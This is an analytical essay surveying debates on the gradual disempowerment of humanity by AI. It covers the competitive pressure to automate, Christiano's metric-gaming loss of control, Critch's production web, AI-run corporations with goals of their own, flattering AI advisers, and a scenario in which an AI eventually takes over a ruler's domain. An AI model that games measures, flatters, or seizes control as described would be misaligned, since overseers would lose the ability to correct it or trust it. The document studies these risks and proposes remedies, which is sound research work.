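Governments automate because they fear falling behind rival states and because machines can process claims more cheaply and consistently than clerks. Rulers may also like that machines never take bribes, build factions or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Even an autocrat with no foreign rival to fear might automate the police so that he no longer had to worry about their loyalty.

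### Why the three may not correct one another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can serve any purpose. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. But governments later used taxes and advertising bans to reduce smoking. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a healthy system may repair a failing one, but nobody can count on it.

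Fixing a problem in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose automation eliminates most wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every household an income. Households can then buy food, but they rely on the state for their income and have less political power to defend it, because the state no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a ministry that protects the public from manipulative AI content gains power over what the public sees. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would solve this, since it would leave the state more exposed to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

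Their most serious reason is that similar incentives act on all three systems. AI companies lobby against rules that would cut their profits, states race one another for military and economic advantage, and some people campaign to reduce the stigma of AI romance. Separate safeguards protect well only if their failures are independent. Three safeguards that each had a one-in-five chance of failing would all fail together once in 125 times if their failures were independent, but once in five if a single cause brought them all down.

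This reasoning shows how failures could spread, but not how strongly people would resist. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if consumers' spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, their share of the economy would fall from 70 percent to 14 percent. The rest might go to computing infrastructure and other projects that no person particularly wanted. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but legislators would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

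Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could flourish in the same way and still have little effect on the direction society takes.

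Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, making food expensive while entertainment cost almost nothing. A state might treat its citizens as a security risk. Relative loss does not automatically lead to absolute disempowerment. Fourteen percent of a vastly larger economy could buy everyone a comfortable life, unless automated industry bid heavily for things whose supply is hard to increase, such as farmland.

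Neither degree of disempowerment is necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have from how likely they are to lose it for good, and calls disempowerment permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore that influence. A country that had automated its tax office but still trained people who could run it would be able to put them back in charge. Even comfortable disempowerment leaves people less able to steer society, though, because people who cannot redirect resources cannot change society's goals later.

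### Forerunners and variants

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow loss of control caused by goals that are easy to measure. Police can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error from the reports will use whichever method works. People correct the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complex for unaided human judgement. Christiano attributes this loss of control to a failure to solve intent alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose control even if engineers solved that problem.

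Critch focused on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. Their goods are so cheap that antitrust regulators, who look for harm to consumers, find no case against them. By the time people see the danger, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

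Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He therefore treats competitive pressure as a control loop that favours faster production, regardless of who carries out each step. If he is right, fixing or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

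Later versions of the argument differ on who loses or how. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the people who run states and companies. It argues that once their revenue comes from AI, they will no longer get a return on schools, wages and welfare, much like the rulers of some oil states. These leaders could stay in charge while everyone else became poor, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the leaders may eventually lose control too.

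*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario in which manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues does not require such a shock. A supervisor could watch for Kasirzadeh's danger by looking for falling resilience, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the usual economic figures might keep improving.

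Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts the process inside government. AI systems that rank information by how much attention it attracts fill the agenda with visible crises. Agencies move their experts from prevention to emergencies and hand more decisions to AI to save time. Their ability to question those decisions then decays, while the AI systems keep following values that people set years earlier. Let *C* be the human capacity to contest AI recommendations and *D* the share of decisions that people delegate. Sahoo's equation is

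*C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − *δD*(*t*) − *α*)

where *α* applies only in years when people leave the capacity unused. With Sahoo's main values, *δ* = 0.08 and *α* = 0.09, full delegation combined with disuse destroys 17 percent of the remaining capacity a year and halves it in under four years. Simulations reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years under other values. Standard safeguards, such as registers for challenging decisions, delay it to between 25 and 35 years.

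Sahoo's equation has no term for growth in capacity through retraining or new hiring, so any steady delegation drives capacity towards zero, whatever the parameter values. Sahoo takes this constant endpoint as a sign that the result is robust, but it follows from the missing term. The check against US budget data does not help, because it gives two incompatible figures for 2007 spending on prevention: $150 billion, and about 86 percent of a federal budget that ran to trillions. The model is useful for describing how skills might decline through disuse, but it does not forecast when that would happen.

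### Where the argument needs competition

Some steps in the argument are factual claims that researchers can check, while others depend on rivals being able to punish anyone who keeps people in charge.

| Step | Kind of claim | Need for competition |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions have served people partly because they needed them | Historical | None |
| AI can do most work in business, culture and government | Forecast about technology | None |
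| Firms and governments will replace people | Partly visible in adoption so far | Strong, except where rulers simply want obedience |
| Owners and officials will let AI act without close supervision | Forecast about behaviour | Strong |
| No country can hold back for long | Forecast about international rivalry | Complete |

Mowshowitz states the premise about supervision that he says the original argument left implicit: whoever insists on directing AI closely will lose to those who let it act alone. This matters because if owners can keep control without losing money or power, the public may still lose influence, but to the owners. Humanity as a whole becomes powerless only if competition forces the owners to give up control too.

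80,000 Hours describes how that might happen. A trading firm or a politician adopts AI and does well, so rivals copy them. Later a company's board overrules its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy. The board still has the authority to overrule them, but shareholders now lose money when it does.

How much an institution loses by keeping people will vary. A company in an open market can lose its customers within months. A court has no competitor to take its cases, so a country that keeps human judges suffers only indirectly, through slower growth or a weaker army. If such caution held growth to 2 percent a year while a rival grew at 5 percent, the rival would double its size relative to the cautious country in about 24 years. At 30 percent growth, it would take less than three. Even a much larger rival may not be able to coerce the cautious country,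 since many small countries live safely beside large ones. The premise is much more plausible if AI brings explosive growth or a decisive military advantage than if it brings a moderate gain in efficiency.

Critch's version with automated banks has the same weak point. In it, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. But countries have kept costly labour and safety laws for decades while trading with others that lack them. Whether they could also keep strict rules on AI depends on how much doing so would hurt their economies, which none of these works measures.

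### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they believe people can still intervene. They would start by measuring it. Statistical offices could report AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Other indicators might include the share of popular media that people create and the complexity of new laws. These figures would help test the argument even if nobody acted on them.

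They also propose limits on AI: human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, cultural norms against excessive autonomy, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to fund households and subsidise human work. They expect these measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a rule reduces profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may lose ground to others. Mowshowitz expects evasion to be easy. An AI system barred from owning property could pay a person to hold it. A human overseer will probably approve a decision they cannot follow if they will lose their job for slowing it down.

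*Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Acting early would help establish payments to citizens, but the tax would also make the state less reliant on their earnings, so later governments might keep the revenue and cut the payments. A constitutional right to a share of the revenue would make that harder, provided the courts could still enforce it.

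Other proposals aim to strengthen people directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that would argue faithfully for a person's interests at machine speed. Sahoo would instead accept some deliberate inefficiency, protecting budgets for prevention and reserving certain decisions for human deliberation, so that officials stay in practice. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. They admit that nobody yet has a compelling picture of such a society.

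## The view that many overlapping authorities can do what no centre can

Advocates of polycentric governance doubt that steering a society requires a complete picture of a good one. Markets and many public services have worked for generations without anyone understanding the whole, and these advocates expect the same approach to work in an automated economy.

### Knowledge that no one holds whole

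In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could get that information. He argued that much of what matters in business is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent may know little except which opportunities are open this week.

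Statistics can't convey this knowledge to the centre, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Nobody can work out from a merchant fleet's total spare capacity which ship has room in which port on a given day. The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so the people who see a change first should be free to act on it.

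Those people know little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek argued that prices give them enough information. Suppose a tin mine closes. Tin becomes more expensive, so its users economise or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them have heard of the mine. Each firm runs its own small control loop, using prices as a summary of what it needs to know about the other firms' loops.

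Hayek argued against a board that planned the whole economy. A bank supervisor who sets a capital requirement needs far less knowledge than such a board would, so Hayek's argument doesn't rule out central oversight. Prices also carry information only about things people buy and sell, so a factory's smoke may ruin the neighbours' laundry without raising the price of anything the factory uses.

### Authorities at several scales

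The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom applied a similar idea to government. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom stresses that citizens can organise the authorities in a polycentric system themselves, at different scales. Some of these authorities are general-purpose governments, and others do a single job, such as managing an irrigation system.

Ostrom's case starts from the number of possible rules. Field researchers had found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a shared fishery, forest or water supply, and more than 100 about when, where and how much each user may take. Nobody can work out the best combination in advance, so every change of rules is an experiment that may fail. If a single authority sets the rules for a whole coast and one change in ten fails, the whole coast suffers each time. If three independent authorities divide the coast, each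 still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only once in 1,000. (Ostrom gives one in 100, which is the figure for two authorities.) An authority whose change fails probably has a neighbour whose rules it can copy.

Local groups and the state both govern Maine's lobster fishery. To fish, a lobsterman has to join a "harbor gang", which controls who may set traps in its waters and secretly destroys the gear of intruders. The state sets minimum and maximum sizes and bans taking females with eggs. In the late 1920s, when stocks were very low and many harbours were failing to enforce their rules, the state threatened to close the fishery. Stocks had rebounded by the late 1930s. When Ostrom wrote, Maine needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 lobstermen, because the gangs did most of the policing.

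Ostrom accepts that under this kind of self-policing, a local elite may run a fishery for its own benefit, exclude people unfairly, or keep old rules long after they stop working. Some groups never organise. Her proposal also relies on larger governments to protect individual rights and to step in when a local body fails.

### Two villages and a big city

Around 1970, reformers wanted to merge the many small police departments around US cities because they considered them wasteful and amateurish. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker tested that view in the Chicago area. They compared two poor, independent Black villages, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city, and surveyed about 500 residents. The city had better resources in almost every respect.

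| | Each village | Each Chicago neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on police | About $40,000 | About $573,000 |
| Yearly pay of a full-time officer | About $4,800 | $9,600 to $12,000 |
| Training | Little formal training | 31-week programme for recruits |
| Residents per member of the elected board or council | Under 1,000 | Over 65,000 |

Residents reported on seven aspects of their own experience, including crimes against them and how the police had acted. The villages did better than the city on three of these, and answers were similar on the other four. Residents also rated the police on eight points. The villages did better on four and were roughly level with the city on the rest. The city spent over 14 times as much per neighbourhood but did not do clearly better on any of these measures.

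The comparison is limited because it covers only five neighbourhoods and measures what residents said rather than how many crimes the police prevented or solved. "Better" could mean a fairly weak statistical association. The villages also kept losing their best officers to better-paid forces nearby. On the other hand, 37 percent of the village sample lived in public housing and none of the city sample did, which Ostrom and Whitaker expected to lower the villages' ratings.

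The $40,000 also understates the cost of policing the villages, because they relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work. This division of work fits the theory rather well. Later research in 80 US metropolitan areas found that policing was more efficient where many departments ran patrols and a few ran radio systems and crime laboratories. Ostrom (2010), in *Organizational economics*, criticised policy advice that treats all police services alike. Patrol depends on local knowledge, whereas a laboratory needs expensive equipment that one village would rarely use.

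### Ashby's law as an argument for many authorities

Vincent Ostrom got to know Ashby at a research centre at Stanford in 1955–56. In a 1995 essay, *Designing Complexity to Govern Complexity*, Elinor Ostrom used Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that varied fisheries and forests need varied institutions at several scales.

A simple example shows why the law can favour many authorities. Suppose ten fisheries each have either plentiful or scarce stocks, independently of the others, which makes 1,024 possible combinations. On Ashby's assumptions, a central agency with eight coast-wide orders can't reduce the number of outcomes below 128, as before. Ten harbour councils that can each open or close their own fishery have 1,024 joint responses, and each council needs to know only whether its own stocks are plentiful or scarce.

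The example works because the fisheries are separate. If boats turned away from one harbour move to the next, the councils have to coordinate, which reduces the variety of actions they can take. Bar-Yam's multiscale version of Ashby's law accounts for this by requiring an organisation to have enough variety at each scale of action to match the problems it faces at that scale.

If twelve inspectors can each search a site or leave it alone, they have 4,096 possible joint actions when they work separately, or 12 bits of variety, but only one person carries out each search. In four teams of three, they have 16 joint actions, or 4 bits, with three people on each search. As a single team they have two, or 1 bit, with all twelve people on the search. Working separately suits a dozen small frauds, while an armed gang calls for all twelve together.

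Bar-Yam's argument against hierarchy is that two branches of a strict hierarchy coordinate only through the person above them both, so their joint behaviour can't be more complex than that person can handle. Branches that also deal directly with one another avoid this limit, although they may still coordinate badly. The limit doesn't apply to work that each branch does alone, and real hierarchies have many informal links between departments. The argument also assumes that a human is at the top. An AI system that could follow a thousand branches at once would raise the limit a great deal.

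### Institutions for AI agents

People can trade with strangers partly because the law establishes who the strangers are and courts can make them pay. AI agents mostly lack such a framework. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare building one to earlier inventions such as legal surnames. The Qin state imposed these in China as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to tax people.

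One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not foresee, and an owner who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee little of what it does. Another option is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. It would then need assets of its own for a court to seize.

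Registration would also allow records of past behaviour, so that traders could avoid an agent that had broken contracts. Hadfield and Koh point out that longer records are not always better, because a permanent blacklist punishes accidents forever and long histories may send all the business to the few agents that already have good ones. They also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as finance or law, possibly limited to approved platforms that can monitor them.

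They leave open whether public or private bodies should do the regulating. In 2023 Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a "regulatory market". The government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of wrongly refused loans, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of the regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The danger is that companies will pick the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings were far too generous. The government could withdraw a lax regulator's licence, but only if it could check the results itself.

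Compulsory insurance would give the job of checking AI agents to a company that loses money when they cause harm. American boiler insurers have inspected the boilers they cover since the 1860s. An insurer of AI agents could likewise test them, charge more for risky ones and refuse to cover the worst. This works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and that a court can trace to an agent. A loss large enough to bankrupt the insurer would still fall on the public.

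Household electricity offers a small working example. The economist Lynne Kiesling wrote a paper on it with the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin, and summarises it in her newsletter, Knowledge Problem. In their test platform, thermostats, car chargers, batteries and water heaters bid for power in a local market, and the resulting price determines which devices run. A family sets priorities, such as a warm house and a charged car by morning, and an agent bids accordingly.

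Kiesling and her co-authors argue that such agents move Hayek's problem without solving it. The family now has to tell the agent what it wants, and people often discover what they want only when they get something else. The family also has to let the agent act without checking every decision, since constant checking would defeat the agent's purpose. Kiesling and her co-authors therefore treat trust as engineers treat safety, as something to design and test, with audits, overrides and safe fallback settings.

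These arrangements put the steps of the control loop in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who senses trouble | Who decides | Who intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with liable owners | The people harmed | Courts | Courts, by making owners pay |
| Agents as legal persons | The people harmed | Courts | Courts, by seizing the agent's assets |
| Licensed agents | Approved platforms | The licensing body | The platform or licensing body, by excluding agents |
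| Regulatory market | Private regulators | Private regulators on methods, government on required results | Private regulators, with government able to withdraw their licences |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers' inspectors and claims staff | Insurers | Insurers, by raising premiums or refusing cover |
| Local energy market | Household devices | Agents, within the family's settings | Devices, with the family able to override them |

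Courts act after the harm, often years later, and insurers may adjust their premiums only once a year. Of the arrangements in the table, only the energy market corrects itself as fast as the agents act, and it does so because engineers designed the bidding rules in advance.

### The case for a centre

Hayek thought that local knowledge could not be centralised. AI can now collect and copy much of it. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that this removes a main reason for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

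The argument rests on a model of who should own what, in which two managers each run a café and both deal with a headquarters. No contract can cover everything, so each party's share of the profits depends partly on what it could earn if negotiations broke down. Owning her café gives a manager a stronger bargaining position, and so more reason to put in effort, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can make them work together.

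Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has the use of one café. Using both cafés under joint direction multiplies that value by λ, which is at least 1. If she works alone with her own café, she achieves only a fraction α of it. The model divides profits by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join the business. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is

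λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés

*v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns her own

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so central ownership is better whenever that inequality holds.

Suppose an extra hour of effort is worth $60 and the manager could achieve a fifth of that alone, so α = 0.2 and λ has to exceed 1.6. If she owns the café, her reward is $10 + $6 = $16. If headquarters owns it and joint direction adds 70 percent, so that λ = 1.7, her reward is $17, and central ownership wins. If she could instead achieve half the value alone, owning the café would bring her $25, and λ would have to exceed 2.5. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since central ownership might still win at a lower λ because headquarters' own effort also counts.

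Hayek's position is the special case in which each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager can hold. A second café then adds nothing to what headquarters and one manager can do together, so λ disappears from the comparison. Local ownership is better because it gives the manager $16 instead of the $10 she gets under central ownership, while headquarters has the same incentives either way. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, and the original condition applies again.

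A second version of the model allows for the limits of the person at the top, much as Bar-Yam's argument does. With *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of *K*, central ownership wins if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6 if headquarters can follow 20 cafés, 2.4 if it can follow 50, and 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI that raises *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, therefore favours the centre even if nothing else changes.

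### Their replies to Hayek

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which AI makes knowledge portable. It can digitise old records, learn skills that experts cannot put into words by studying traces of their work, and find patterns that no person would have noticed. Hayek's examples of local knowledge included surplus stock that only someone nearby would know about, but Walmart's headquarters can now see such stock in its sales data.

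They cite the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s had a central computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest US retailers' share of retail sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. The share of spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. Most of this shift happened before modern AI, and computers were not the only cause, so the trend is consistent with their model but does not test it.

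Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. People may be better at reading a face or handling a rare case that is missing from the data. A distant controller may react too slowly, and the law may require a human judge or pilot. Even AI systems cannot write contracts that foresee everything. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. AI has progressed since they wrote in 2025, so it is unwise to base the case for local control on what machines cannot do.

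One of the better replies from Hayek's followers is Martinelli's *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024), which argues that a public planning body cannot replace entrepreneurs, however good its AI is, because abolishing the market also removes the people whose initiative drives it. This is a reason to doubt state planning, but it leaves open whether a few huge firms could dominate a market that still exists.

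Information can also travel outwards. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if a headquarters' expertise becomes easy to copy, a local owner can have it too, so an independent café could do analysis that only a chain can afford now. Firms may also shrink. They exist partly because buying everything from outsiders is troublesome, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut the cost of dealing in markets dramatically. Hadfield and Koh describe the opposite possibility, in which AI lowers the cost of coordination inside firms and a few giant firms suddenly replace many specialists. The outcome depends on which cost falls further, and nobody has yet measured λ or α across an automated economy.

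The model also measures success by total output. A chain of cafés can be more productive than a hundred independent ones while the neighbourhood loses all say over what the chain serves. So Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a strong argument that firms may centralise, but not that oversight bodies should. If they are right about firms, local authorities will face much larger companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that such companies can lobby more effectively and may control the AI systems through which people get their news.

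### When many authorities share one weakness

Ostrom's arithmetic about the coast holds only if the authorities fail independently, and even a partly shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit. If half of each authority's one-in-ten risk comes from an AI adviser they share, all three will fail together about one time in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

Hadfield and Koh expect errors to be more closely correlated among AI agents than among people, because firms can copy the same agent many times. Correlated errors also damage the price system Hayek relied on. If shopping agents make random mistakes and no buyer is big enough to move prices alone, the mistakes cancel out. But if most of the agents favour the same marketplace, prices there will reflect their bias as well as what people want.

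Governments could respond by deliberately protecting diversity. They could refuse to license a private regulator that relied on the same AI model as its rivals, or require an agency to check important decisions with a second supplier's system. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that rules on data portability and compatibility can help new suppliers enter a market. But different suppliers may train on much the same data and make the same mistakes. A harbour council also cannot tell whether every other council has bought the same AI adviser, so someone who can see what councils along the whole coast are using has to check.

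### Harms that no local body owns

Some harms are also too widely spread for any local body to deal with. Ostrom recognised that a village fishing part of a large stock has little reason to hold back if others can take what it leaves. Her remedy was a larger authority that binds everyone. In the mid-1970s a court confirmed that Indian tribes in Washington State had treaty rights to half the salmon passing through their usual fishing areas. The state and 21 tribes then had to manage the fish together. With the state involved, each group could conserve salmon knowing that the others were doing the same.

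Markets full of AI agents may have the same problem. Kiesling describes simulations by the researchers Imas and Krishnan in which everyone used an agent. Each user had good reason to, but together the agents caused so much congestion that welfare fell by 88 percent. The agents did not develop prices on their own, but most of the gains returned when the researchers added a price mechanism. As Kiesling observes, this supports Hayek's view of what prices can do. It also shows that somebody may have to set up the market first, which no individual user could do.

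Within a country, a legislature or court can play that part, as a court did for the salmon. Polycentric governance therefore works best where problems are local and a larger authority backs the smaller ones. Harms that cross borders are harder to control, because no world court can force countries to manage AI agents together as the American court forced Washington State and the tribes to share their fish. Governments would have to agree to do it, and each would be tempted to leave the burden to the others.

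## The view that ownership, law and loyal AI keep people in charge

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument accept that AI will do most of the work and make many of the decisions, but expect people to stay in charge of it. The researcher Tom Davidson makes the fullest case for this in his post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers the economy, culture and the state. Jan Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments.

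### Income without wages

Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages. But the income from production still has to go to somebody, and by default it goes to the people who own the companies, chips and land. AI can invest for an owner, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today, so she does not have to be clever to keep up. Competition does not force her to give up ownership either, because her AI can trade without supervision and still pay her the profits.

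Davidson gives two reasons why it may not matter much that AI systems might also earn money of their own. Copies of an AI system would compete for the same work, which would push their pay down towards the cost of their computing power and leave them little to save. If they did earn more, governments could tax that income at over 50 percent and give the money to people. One co-author replied that by the first argument corporations could never grow either, since competition also pushes their revenue towards their costs. In practice, some corporations earn a surplus, reinvest it and build lasting advantages. Davidson granted that AI pay would probably not fall all the way to the cost of computing power.

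Most people own little capital, so Davidson suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everyone a sum that they must invest, and let them spend only the return. A sum of $500,000 earning 4 percent after inflation would pay $20,000 a year, and parliament would not have to vote for the payments each year.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so the state would matter more than it does now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author gave the good answer that a worker who loses his savings can still live on his wages, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Under Davidson's scheme, everyone would depend on their property as the pensioner depends on her pension.

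The same co-author pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were then private companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but the general problem remains. Suppose the public owns 90 percent of an economy's assets and these grow by 5 percent a year, while the other 10 percent belongs to companies the public can't invest in and grows by 30 percent a year. After ten years the public would own about half of the total. As another commenter noted, the investors in those companies would still be people, so such barriers would concentrate wealth without taking it from humanity.

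### Companies that AI runs and people own

For income to reach its owners, there must be a legal way to identify the person behind each AI system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. Every contract or payment would need the company's digital certificate, and a public registry would list what each of its AI agents may do. If an agent could commit the company to no more than $10,000, a larger deal would fail, like a card payment over the credit limit. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through such companies, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

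Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. They answer that without A-corps, the returns from automation may go to the few companies that develop AI. A government can at least tax an A-corp's assets and redistribute them.

However, Arbel and colleagues' proposal fits poorly with Davidson's assumption that owners decide what their wealth is for. They expect the AI managers of an A-corp to have their own goals and to spend the company's assets on those goals. The proposal depends on this, because a manager that needs money for its goals has a reason to avoid fines. The registry would therefore show whom to tax or sue, but the person it named might have little say in what the company did.

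### Who decides what people want

Davidson expects AI to produce most culture, but thinks people will still shape it because they will have the money to pay for what they like. He argues that people harmed by addictive or manipulative material would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who flourished. He admits that this argument is not conclusive.

Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but Kulveit objects that culture forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore influence what people are willing to pay for. His example is anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, which influence right-wing debate in the United States and, he says, the thinking of Elon Musk. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But a co-author pointed out that those owners may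 be shareholders in companies that compete for clicks, and that plenty of people already produce clickbait for money.

One reader offered a more hopeful comparison. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who mocked people like them, because hardly anyone on their side was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy for any side to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 percent of new material, that material might be as engaging as the other 99 percent, and people could choose it if they found it more appealing. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will outproduce people, but it does not help if the companies that recommend material never show people the 1 percent.

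### Leaders with honest advisers

Davidson is most confident in his argument about the state. He thinks a few dozen people lead the countries and companies that matter most in AI. If engineers have solved alignment, these leaders can have superhuman advisers who honestly warn them that they are about to lose power. They would badly want to prevent that, and a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly can punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

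He therefore guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He had spent a couple of days on the question, and the figure does not come from a model. Because it is a ratio, everyone losing power would still have a 2 percent chance if the other dangers had a 20 percent chance. A co-author made the related point that a risk only has to be plausible enough to deserve attention, even if other risks are more likely.

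Whether solving alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on what "solved" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen if AI systems did what their developers wanted and settled conflicts between those wants without serious error. He agrees that it could not happen if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but that definition assumes the social problem is already solved. Davidson replied that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

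Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control states and large companies today. He argues that a person at the top often serves the institution more than it serves them. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could use the money. The king now has neither power, though the authority still bears his title. Another reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to the others. The British case shows that an office can outlast its power, but it doesn't show that the person holding the office would not notice losing it.

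Leaders might also carry on despite seeing the danger. One co-author imagines a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI takes over his domain. As more rulers accept such deals, the rest find it harder to compete without one. Another co-author doubts that truthful advisers would solve the problem, since political leaders already choose bad advisers when good ones are available.

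Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he expected. In one version, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering truthful AI and come to believe their own products. In another, two countries want a treaty, but neither can check that the other's AI will keep it. A proper check would require each country to let the other's AI inspect its training data and code, and neither trusts the other's AI enough to allow that. He still thinks such a collapse is unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

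He would also leave most of the work on this problem until it appears. A slow process gives people time to study it, and millions of AI researchers could spend those years improving alignment. A coup or a sudden AI takeover would not give people that time. Waiting is reasonable if the people who notice the problem still have the power to fix it.

### Resistance

Davidson relies mainly on people at the top, while Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects everyone else to resist. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, treat the public largely as onlookers. Their scenarios include a lot of positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but no negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a response that slows or reverses the process.

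People's beliefs about AI could start such a response even if those beliefs are wrong. A rumour can ruin a sound bank by frightening its customers into withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who fought for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

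He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and social security, and China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. A drift that went far in the United States might therefore stall elsewhere. If enough people expect superhuman AI, they could even act to stop it before it exists. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

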